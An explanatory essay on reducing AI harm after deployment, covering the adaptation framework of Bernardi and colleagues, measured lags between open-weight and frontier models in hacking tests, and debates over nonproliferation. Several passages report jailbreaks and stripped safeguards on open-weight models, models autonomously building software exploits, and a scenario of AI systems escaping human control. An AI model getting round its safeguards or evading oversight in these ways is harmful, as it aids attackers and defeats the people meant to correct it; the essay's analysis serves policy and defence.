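# Reducing Harm from AI After Deployment: Interventions at the Use, Initial Harm and Impact Stages

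## How an AI system leads to harm, and where society can step in

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), adaptation means changing the world around AI systems to reduce the harm they do. A bank adapts to AI-written scams when it holds back a suspicious transfer, and a hospital adapts to the risk of hackers using AI to bring down the electricity grid when it installs backup power. Much of the work on risks from advanced AI aims instead to change what a model can do or who can use it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, or they restrict access to the models.

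Climate policy has long made a similar distinction between cutting emissions to limit warming and adapting to the warming that happens anyway, for example by building flood defences. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to AI and develop a framework for it. Three of the five authors were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the others were at Stanford and Oxford. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems, and in an appendix they worry that readers will mistake the paper for a call to relax those controls.

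### The causal chain

The framework starts from a causal chain of five steps that leads from the development of an AI system to harm. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the chain with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people to obtain passwords or files.

- Development: someone builds an AI system or capability. Here, a company trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing emails.
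- Diffusion: the system becomes available to users, among them a cybercriminal.
- Use: someone operates the system in a way that could cause harm. The criminal has the model turn out spear-phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer.
- Initial harm: the use leads to a first harmful event. An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the company's sensitive files.
- Impact: further damage follows. The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

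"Use" covers accidents as well as crimes. Bernardi and colleagues note that "operation" would be the more general word, since an AI system that has escaped human control may have no user. In one of their longer examples, no one intends harm. Companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than human judgement (the use). Eventually AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale, with no human in a position to oversee them (the initial harm). Some of those decisions turn out much worse than a human's would have been, and in the extreme case society cannot regain control (the impact).

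An initial harm is roughly an event that would "by default" leave someone worse off or violate someone's rights. The words "by default" allow for later help. For example, a worker who loses a job to AI and then receives compensation above the old salary has suffered an initial harm, even though the eventual financial impact is positive.

The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. Bernardi and colleagues advise choosing one event of interest and arranging the other steps around it. For example, a security team could choose "unauthorised access to our computers" as the initial harm, then list uses that lead to it, such as phishing or a disloyal insider, and impacts that might follow, from stolen data to an attack on physical infrastructure. Accidents leave even more room for choice, because there is no criminal's plan whose first success could mark the initial harm.

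### What can be done at each step

A different type of measure acts just before each step. Capability controls affect which capabilities developers build. To counter spear phishing, a developer could train the model to refuse requests for deceptive emails, or make it harder to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring its safeguards). Diffusion controls affect who gets access and on what terms. The developer could keep the model on its own servers, where it can add safeguards and cut off customers who break the rules. Bernardi and colleagues call both types "capability-modifying interventions". The other three types are forms of adaptation.

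Avoidance makes the harmful use harder, costlier or rarer. For example, the arms manufacturer could make its staff's names and contact details hard to find, so that the criminal has fewer people to write to.

Defence makes the initial harm less likely or smaller when a harmful use does occur. If phishing emails reach a company's staff, for example, anti-phishing training and software that warns about suspicious messages can help them avoid being deceived. The company can also let only a handful of people open its most sensitive files, and require a colleague's approval, so that deceiving one employee isn't enough to get access.

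Remedy reduces the further harm that follows after the initial harm has happened. In this case, the criminal already has the files. If the company has planted false documents among them, the foreign state that buys them cannot be sure which ones are real. Governments can also make it less attractive for weapons engineers to work for that state, since documents are often of little use without know-how that isn't written down.

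In the blog post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi retells the example with ordinary people as the victims. The criminals want money, the initial harm is the theft of someone's login details, and the impact is the loss of their savings. Avoidance means passing laws against fraud and visibly enforcing them, defence means better spam filters and a more suspicious public, and remedy means insurance or compensation. Although the tool and the trick are the same as before, almost every measure changes because the targets and losses are different.

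These lists are illustrations. Bernardi and colleagues offer the longer examples in their paper to help people brainstorm, and state that they make no claim about how likely the threats are or whether the suggested measures have merit. The framework can't show whether anti-phishing training protects anyone, for instance, so that would have to be tested in trials.

Bernardi and colleagues borrow from military strategy to distinguish two ways avoidance can work. Mazarr (2018), in *Understanding Deterrence*, a review of the field for the RAND Corporation, defines deterrence by denial as making an action infeasible or unlikely to succeed. Hiding the staff directory is an example. Deterrence by punishment threatens severe penalties if the action occurs, such as a credible prospect of prison. Mazarr reports that most classic studies suggest denial is more reliable, because an aggressor may doubt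 that the defender will carry out a threat. Those studies concern states and armies, so they apply to email fraud only by analogy, but a fraudster who works anonymously from another country has at least as much reason to doubt the threat.

Mazarr adds that a capability to deny amounts to a capability to defend, which slightly blurs the framework's distinction between defence and avoidance. If a company's staff reliably spot fake emails, a criminal who knows this may choose another target or give up. Defence can then also prevent attempts, as avoidance does. But this effect depends on what the criminal believes. Training that nobody outside the company knows about will stop some emails from succeeding without discouraging anyone from sending them.

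### Hard cases

A measure counts as adaptation if it does not change which AI capabilities exist or who has access to them, regardless of who carries it out. AI companies can therefore take adaptation measures, while controls on access are not adaptation even when a government imposes them.

Suppose an AI company catches a customer using its model for phishing and closes the account. Closing the account is a diffusion control because it changes who has access to the model, even though it comes after the use and looks like a response to harm. Bernardi and colleagues list it as a diffusion control. If the company also warns the people the customer was targeting, the warning is adaptation.

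A measure's type depends on where in the chain it has its effect, not when someone carries it out. Bernardi and colleagues count criminal penalties as avoidance, even though a court imposes them after the damage, because their main purpose in the framework is to discourage the next offender, and that effect comes before the use. The company has to put the planted documents on its servers before any attack, but they are a remedy because they take effect only after the theft.

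Staged release, in which a developer opens a model to gradually larger groups, is a diffusion control by the same test. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend it in a paper about adaptation, because it gives society more time to adapt. If people don't use that time well, the delay only postpones the harm.

Some measures have parts that fall into different categories under the test. To label AI-made images, for example, a developer can build a generator that adds a hidden mark to its images, which is a capability control, and a social network can check uploads for the mark and label them, which is defence. Neither is much use alone. Another example is the proposal, which Bernardi and colleagues support, to give defenders AI systems that find and fix flaws in software. Deciding who gets such a system is a matter of diffusion, while fixing the flaws is defence.

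The paper does not always apply its own definition of adaptation strictly. One of its defences against losing control to AI decision-makers is heavy investment in making AI systems act as humans wish. This is hard to count as adaptation, since it mostly means changing the systems. The inconsistency matters little, but it shows that the categories are more useful for prompting ideas than for sorting them.

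### Expected harm as a product

Bernardi and colleagues give no formula. A simple one, offered here purely as an illustration, makes it easier to see how avoidance, defence and remedy combine:

Expected harm = (number of harmful uses) × (chance of initial harm per use) × (average impact per initial harm)

Avoidance lowers the number of uses, defence lowers the chance that a use succeeds, and remedy lowers the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 AI-assisted scam attempts, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim £5,000. That makes 200 victims and a total loss of £1 million. Now suppose society halves each factor in turn.

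| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per victim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 10,000 | 2% | £5,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Avoidance halves the attempts | 5,000 | 2% | £5,000 | £500,000 |
| Defence also halves the success rate | 5,000 | 1% | £5,000 | £250,000 |
| Remedy also halves the loss | 5,000 | 1% | £2,500 | £125,000 |

Three measures that each fail half the time can together cut harm to one eighth of its original level. Halving any one factor reduces the total by the same proportion, so a government that can fund only one measure should look for the cheapest way to halve a factor, at any stage in the chain. Each added measure saves less in absolute terms, however. A refund scheme that would save victims £500,000 on its own saves them only £125,000 when added to the other two measures. A refund also shifts the loss to the bank or the taxpayer, which the formula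 leaves out if it counts only what victims lose.

### Displacement and dependence

All of this assumes that changing one factor leaves the others alone. Against people who think and adjust, that is often false.

The best-known problem is displacement, the shift of harmful activity to other targets, tools or places. Suppose one bank's precautions stop 5,000 of the 10,000 attempts against its customers, for an apparent saving of £500,000. If 2,000 of those attempts move to a second bank with weaker checks, where 4% succeed, they produce 80 new victims and £400,000 of new losses, so the true saving is £100,000. If 2,500 move, there is no overall saving, although the first bank's figures still show one of £500,000.

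Research on ordinary crime gives some reason for optimism about displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means measures that change the setting of a crime, such as better locks or lighting. It found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations, and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the measure's intended target, in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall assessment, the crime that moved to other places tended to be smaller than the reduction the project had achieved. So displacement is common enough to check for but usually too small to cancel the gain. However, researchers know most about crime that moves to a nearby street. The same percentages may not hold online, because a scammer with an AI model can find new targets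 by changing a mailing list, while a burglar has to travel to a new neighbourhood.

Dependence between the factors causes subtler errors. The 10,000 attempts might consist of 8,000 crude ones, of which 0.5% succeed, and 2,000 skilled ones, of which 8% succeed. That still makes 200 victims and an average success rate of 2%. A measure that deters 5,000 of the crude attempts halves the number of uses, as in the table, but prevents only 25 successes. The loss falls to £875,000 instead of £500,000, because the remaining attempts are more dangerous on average. Criminals may also respond to a better spam filter by sending more messages, which AI makes cheap to produce. If the success rate halves and the number of attempts doubles, the number of victims does not change.

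Multiplying averages can mislead even when nobody reacts to anything. If half of all years are quiet, with 5,000 attempts of which 1% succeed, and half are bad, with 15,000 attempts of which 3% succeed, the averages are again 10,000 attempts and a 2% success rate. Multiplying them gives 200 victims a year, but the real average is 250, because quiet years have 50 victims and bad years have 450.

Security analysts have argued over this for years, because some methods for ranking terrorist threats to American infrastructure multiply much the same factors, under the names threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the product ignores correlations among its factors and can misdirect spending on protection. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*,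 gave an example. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can afford to cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. On a conventional analysis, the attacker will pick B, so the defender should spend all the money on protecting against B.

But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A. Guarding only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average (60% of 900,000). Splitting the protection saves 576,000, of which 480,000 come from cases where the attacker uses B and 96,000 from cases where the attacker switches to A and succeeds. The conventional analysis goes wrong because it treats the attacker's choice as a fixed probability,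 like the chance of an earthquake. Cox proposes predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence with that response in mind.

Splitting a risk into factors is still useful. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that threat, vulnerability and consequence are a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts. That conclusion does not imply that multiplying the parts gives a reliable result. For AI, the formula can likewise help identify what a measure should change, but judging how much good the measure did requires looking at the total harm, including harm to people the measure was never meant to cover.

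### Resilience and the adaptation cycle

Because attackers adjust and AI models improve, a measure that works this year may not work next year. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Put the suitable responses into practice and measure their effectiveness.

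The measurements in the last step show which risks remain, and the cycle begins again. Resilience, as the paper uses the term, is a society's capacity to keep carrying out this cycle of adaptation.

The cycle depends first on information. Some is available before a model exists, for example when developers report large training runs. Tests for dangerous capabilities add more before release. After release, more comes from data on who uses the model and for what, and finally from incident reports. Early information is the most useful because it leaves time to respond, but it is also the least certain, since it is hard to predict from a large training run what criminals will do with the finished model. Incident reports are more concrete, but they arrive after someone has already been harmed. Even then it can be hard to tell what part AI played, since a victim of phishing, for example, rarely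 knows who or what wrote the email.

In the second step, researchers look for measures that would break the chain, and weigh their cost and their side effects on legitimate activity. Sometimes the right measure does not exist yet, just as airbags did not exist when cars first became dangerous. Bernardi and colleagues suggest comparing measures through modelling, controlled trials and natural experiments. For example, a company could train a random half of its staff to recognise phishing and see whether that half clicks on fewer malicious links.

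The third step often fails even when the first two have gone well. Governments took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people widely understood them. Bernardi and colleagues name three obstacles: the people who must act may not share an understanding of the problem, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. They expect AI to be harder to address than smoking because the technology changes quickly, the effects could be very large, and the path from use to damage is often indirect. Some harms may also be difficult to reverse. If automation caused sudden mass unemployment and then political unrest, help that would have been enough at the start might no longer be enough.

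Other authors use the word resilience more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses it for how well a society can absorb shocks, adapt to them and recover. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) also includes absorbing shocks and adapting to them, and adds the capacity to "transform access to resources". A town with large stores of food and fuel could get through a cyberattack on the power grid, and so be resilient in the broader sense. By the definition of Bernardi and colleagues, the same town would have one good remedy but little resilience if it had no means of noticing that the next attack will be of another kind.

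The idea has spread since 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of shared priorities by AI researchers from many countries, cites Bernardi and colleagues and calls the handling of emerging risks a "final pillar" of risk management. It also notes a difficulty with any such cycle, since societies get better at recovering from disruptions by going through them repeatedly, and severe disruptions offer few chances to practise. It proposes working on existing AI harms so that governments and companies have some experience before larger ones arrive.

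## The case for acting after deployment, and the case against relying on it

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why society can't rely only on controlling AI systems. A given capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time, so controls have to cover more developers. Safeguards fail or people remove them, and controls block good uses along with bad ones. Critics of adaptation can accept much of this and still doubt that society can adapt quickly enough, or that the public should have to pay for it.

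### Cheaper models, weak safeguards and lost benefits

The computing power alone for training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues expect better chips and training methods to keep pushing costs down. A licence requirement for anyone who trains a model above some fixed level would apply to a few large companies at first, but later to small firms and perhaps one day to private citizens. They consider licensing that broad impractical and undesirable.

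These figures are better evidence about cost than about how many developers matter. GPT-3 was well behind the best models by 2024, and few organisations come near the frontier at any given time. In 2026 the open-weight models that did best in government hacking tests came from three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. To stop this year's capabilities from spreading, the United States would have to persuade or obstruct a few Chinese firms, which may be no easier than policing thousands of small developers. But once a firm has published a model, other people can run it without training their own. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

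Safeguards can fail for several reasons. Some developers never add them. The French company Mistral released some models without them so that users could devise their own. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and people without the weights can use jailbreaks to get around them. Models also leak. Meta made its Llama model available to researchers on request, and a week later anyone could get it online.

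Tests in 2026 support this point for open-weight models. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that Z.ai's model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used known jailbreaks. But it never refused when they asked it to build software attacks without mentioning a malicious purpose. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at the American AI company Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution.

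The evidence against safeguards on published weights is much stronger than the evidence against safeguards in general. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard or ban a user. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, and gave early access to selected security partners, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once it published the weights, it no longer had those options and could not withdraw the model.

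The burden on legitimate users is clearest in biology. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may stop a would-be terrorist, but it also stops students and scientists who are trying to fight disease. Restrictions on open release also limit legitimate uses. For example, a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to a developer, and outside researchers can study how the model works. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

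But adaptation can burden honest people too. To protect elections, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social networks could demand proof that a human is behind each new account. That would inconvenience every new user to stop some bots. A bank that holds back suspicious transfers will delay some genuine ones. Adaptation may burden legitimate users more or less than control does, depending on the measures compared. A narrow filter on a few dangerous laboratory methods, for example, could easily be less of a nuisance than identity checks for everyone.

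### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why falling costs matter more for some goals than for others. She distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". Policies with frontier targets concern the most advanced systems at any given time, while those with fixed-capability targets concern one ability, such as helping a novice to hack the American power grid or to make smallpox in a garage.

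The cost of training the best model has been rising, so few organisations can do it, and governments can keep track of them. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner thinks it often takes only a couple of years before a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough for their purposes, which is a fixed level, so the cost of getting one falls too.

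She compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is one reason nuclear controls have been enforceable.

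Toner's alternative is to use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when a dangerous capability first appears in a restricted model and ends when the capability is widely available. With a good forecast, preparations can start even earlier. During the buffer, power companies could improve their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring or plan for recovery from large cyberattacks. Defenders can also use the restricted models themselves, but Toner treats this as only one part of the strategy because much of what society needs, such as stockpiled masks, has little to do with AI.

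Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: developers can delay wide release, and researchers can get better at predicting which capabilities are coming. She argued that the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written in connection with its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. She supports some controls on access as a way to gain time, but objects to a plan that depends on keeping the capability restricted forever.

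### How long the buffer is

The best measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier concern hacking, and many come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months for leading open-weight models. In earlier internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

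AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Of these, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with 3 to 10 years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

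The other kind of test was a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that the model has to attack without human help. In one range, The Last Ones, an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI measured the lag by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two release dates.

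Others have used different tests. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on its own set of hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks in a study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, scored GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability. The latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), used three new ranges with stronger security.

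| Who measured | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | open models in general | closed models in general | 5.7 months |
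| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out |

The results agree fairly well, considering how much the methods differ. It is less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI concluded in December that the lag had "broadly held" since July. Epoch AI put the lag for AI capabilities in general at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

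AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. The ranges in the July study had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. When a model gets stuck halfway, it is hard to tell whether it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long task. The results cover only hacking, and the lag in biology may not be the same.

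A lag in months can also fail to show how far apart two models are in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Three months later, in a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In another test, the American models turned about half of 41 known browser flaws into attacks that let them run any code, while Kimi K3 did not turn any of the flaws into such attacks. At that point nobody could know how long the buffer for the new abilities would last, because a lag can only be measured once someone has caught up.

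In the autumn, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, an article on a web-hosting company's blog. Kimi K3.1 Pro then performed about as well as Mythos 5. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two for Mythos 5. That is too few attempts to show which model is better. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

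By then the most capable models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into it. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach this level in 2027, so the buffer for that capability has already begun.

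Wide availability does not necessarily lead to immediate disaster. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a month is a short time to plan a major attack and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any.

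### The case for keeping capabilities restricted

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for the opposing approach, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious actors, somewhat as governments do with the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

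AI may soon make it much easier to release an engineered disease or shut down a power grid. Enough people want to do such things that some will try. Society can't reliably stop them today, and one success could kill thousands or millions. Threats of punishment do little to deter someone who is willing to die. It would be reckless to let everyone have the capability and hope that defences work every time.

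According to Toner's summary, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan has three parts. "Compute security" means tracking advanced chips so that they don't reach the wrong hands. "Information security" means protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft. "AI safeguards" are technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang separately propose a form of mutual deterrence to address the race between great powers to build superintelligent AI.

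Toner agrees that the danger is real and that defences are inadequate, but doubts that restrictions can hold for more than a couple of years. The events of 2026 mostly support her. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models. By November, anyone could download a Moonshot model that did as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Better protection against theft wouldn't have prevented this, since Moonshot published the weights itself. Tighter limits on chips might have slowed Moonshot down. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, and the lag might be even shorter without those limits, but no one has measured that.

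Defenders of nonproliferation can reply that it has hardly been tried. Controls in 2026 fell mainly on companies that were already cautious. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of new models did not cover open-source models. A serious attempt would need an agreement with China, which also has power stations and hospitals to protect. As long as only a handful of firms can build models near the frontier, such an agreement would not require monitoring every laptop. But the fall in costs that Toner describes would make it harder to enforce each year.

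Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel take a more selective approach in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2025), since restricting a capability may prevent more good use than misuse. They argue that restrictions are warranted when the potential harm is large, other measures are not enough, and there is a targeted way to restrict the capability. They apply these conditions to predicting new toxins, creating harmful images and automating spear phishing.

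The conditions give different results for different threats. There is a good case for restricting a tool that designs new poisons, because it could do enormous damage, it has relatively few users, and society has no quick defence against an unknown poison. Phishing emails do less damage per attack, spam filters and bank checks prevent some of it, and the ability to write a convincing email is useful to almost everyone. A developer can hardly remove that ability without ruining the model, so society has to rely mostly on adaptation. Anderljung is also the senior author of the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, and the two positions fit together well. A restriction that meets all three conditions can still fail if someone else publishes an equivalent model, so the conditions help to identify where a longer buffer is most valuable but can't guarantee that one is available.

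Some of this dispute is about wording. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time. She wants much the same. She disagrees with them about what should happen after the delay ends and how much surveillance is acceptable to extend it.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and computers did. In a 2026 response, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed about jobs, since employment and growth figures still looked ordinary, but disagreed about danger. AI models can develop abilities that their developers did not expect, and he thought this justified extraordinary government action, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous.

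Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. They concede at the start that their forecast of slow economic change depends on how long organisations take to adopt new tools, and that a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument for calm about jobs therefore doesn't apply to misuse.

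They describe three features that make an intervention "extraordinary". The first is that it acts on predicted harm instead of demonstrated harm. The second is that it restricts parties who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal misuses. The third is that it bypasses the normal legislative process, for example through emergency powers. An intervention with one of these features can still be justified, but each feature means it needs a stronger justification.

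Much of the essay is about the burdens of restricting access to AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. AI would be harder to contain because the techniques for building it are widely known. If export controls and voluntary tests gain only a few months, governments that want more time will have to license models, restrict open weights, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such restrictions to say how far they would go.

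The case for acting after deployment also draws on earlier scares. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a draft bill in the US Senate would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online, but the final law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. It eventually gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. When internet worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, the response was better software, faster updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on access to computers.

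Encryption is a doubtful comparison, because it mainly protects its users, while a system that breaks into computers is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan give a better example: "fuzzers", programs that bombard software with random input to find flaws. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years and are free to download, yet they have become a standard defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But a fuzzer only finds the flaw. A skilled person usually still has to turn it into a working attack, which models like Mythos Preview can now do alone. The history of fuzzers is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that automating this second step will turn out equally well.

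Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, but admit that governments have done badly at it and call the policy response so far "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local authorities to act on good information. American government is poor at this because it has many veto points and procedures. Restricting a few AI companies takes only a decision by the president, and it places the burden on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan understand the appeal of such restrictions but prefer to repair ordinary policymaking. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now may later have to resort to harsher and less effective controls.

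This admission weakens their case more than they allow. A fair comparison has to consider both nonproliferation and resilience as governments would carry them out in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan are realistic about leaks in controls but more hopeful about reform in Washington. Their strongest point still holds, though. If a country relies only on restrictions, a single advance that makes training cheaper could leave it with no protection. A country with better-defended hospitals keeps that benefit whoever publishes the next model, and it is also safer from ordinary hackers.

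### Whether society can adapt in time

A buffer of 4 to 7 months helps only those who can act within that time. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may have scanners that run on old software and cannot be switched off. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Even fast-moving companies may be too slow. Firefox now ships updates every week, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases in an offline test environment. The model had the help of fixes that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users.

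A simple calculation, again only an illustration, shows how delay and speed trade off:

Months of exposure = months needed to adapt − (months of forecast + months of lag)

Suppose a group of hospitals needs 24 months to replace its vulnerable systems, a good forecast gives 4 months' warning, and open-weight models lag by 5 months. The hospitals are exposed for 15 months. If controls double the lag to 10 months, the exposure falls to 10 months. If the hospitals instead finish the work in 12 months, it falls to 3 months. An extra month of lag reduces exposure as much as a month saved in the work, provided the work has begun. If the hospitals wait until the open model comes out before they start, neither the forecast nor the lag helps, and they are exposed for the full 24 months.

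Toner recognises the problem. She worries that several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and says she wouldn't like society's chances in that case. New techniques could also make models that are already public suddenly more dangerous, which would leave no buffer. She still thinks effort is better spent on using the buffer than on a permanent restriction, which could be true even if both strategies fail.

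Bernardi and colleagues take some encouragement from Britain, where the number of pedestrians hit by cars and the number of smokers both rose and then fell. They credit some of the progress on the roads to speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful pedestrians. These examples show that societies can greatly reduce the harm from something without banning it. British road deaths reached a peacetime peak of almost 8,000 in 1966 and are now below 2,000 a year, even though there are far more cars on the road.

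The trouble with relying on adaptation is that it can be slow. Britain did not make front-seat passengers wear seat belts until 1983, decades after driving became common. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, but England did not ban smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places until 2007. Very large numbers of people died in the meantime. Even if adapting to AI takes a tenth as long, it will take several times longer than the buffer AISI has measured.

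Adaptation also didn't achieve these successes alone. Driving licences and age limits on tobacco control who gets access, so they correspond to diffusion controls. Crumple zones change the product, like capability controls. Speed limits and smoke-free pubs are closer to adaptation. The history of cars and cigarettes is therefore better evidence for combining the strategies than for preferring one of them. Cars and cigarettes also don't adapt to new safety rules, whereas criminals look for weak points in them, and the steady toll of deaths gave researchers plenty of data on what worked.

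Climate change gives more warning than AI does, but large adaptation projects are still slow. Scientists can predict rising seas decades ahead, and engineers know how to build sea walls. Yet after the North Sea flood of 1953 killed about 300 people in England, the Thames Barrier didn't come into operation until 1982. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. Most of the money goes to cutting emissions, and few climate experts would suggest that flood defences make those cuts unnecessary. It seems right to be just as cautious about relying on adaptation for AI, where warnings arrive only months ahead.

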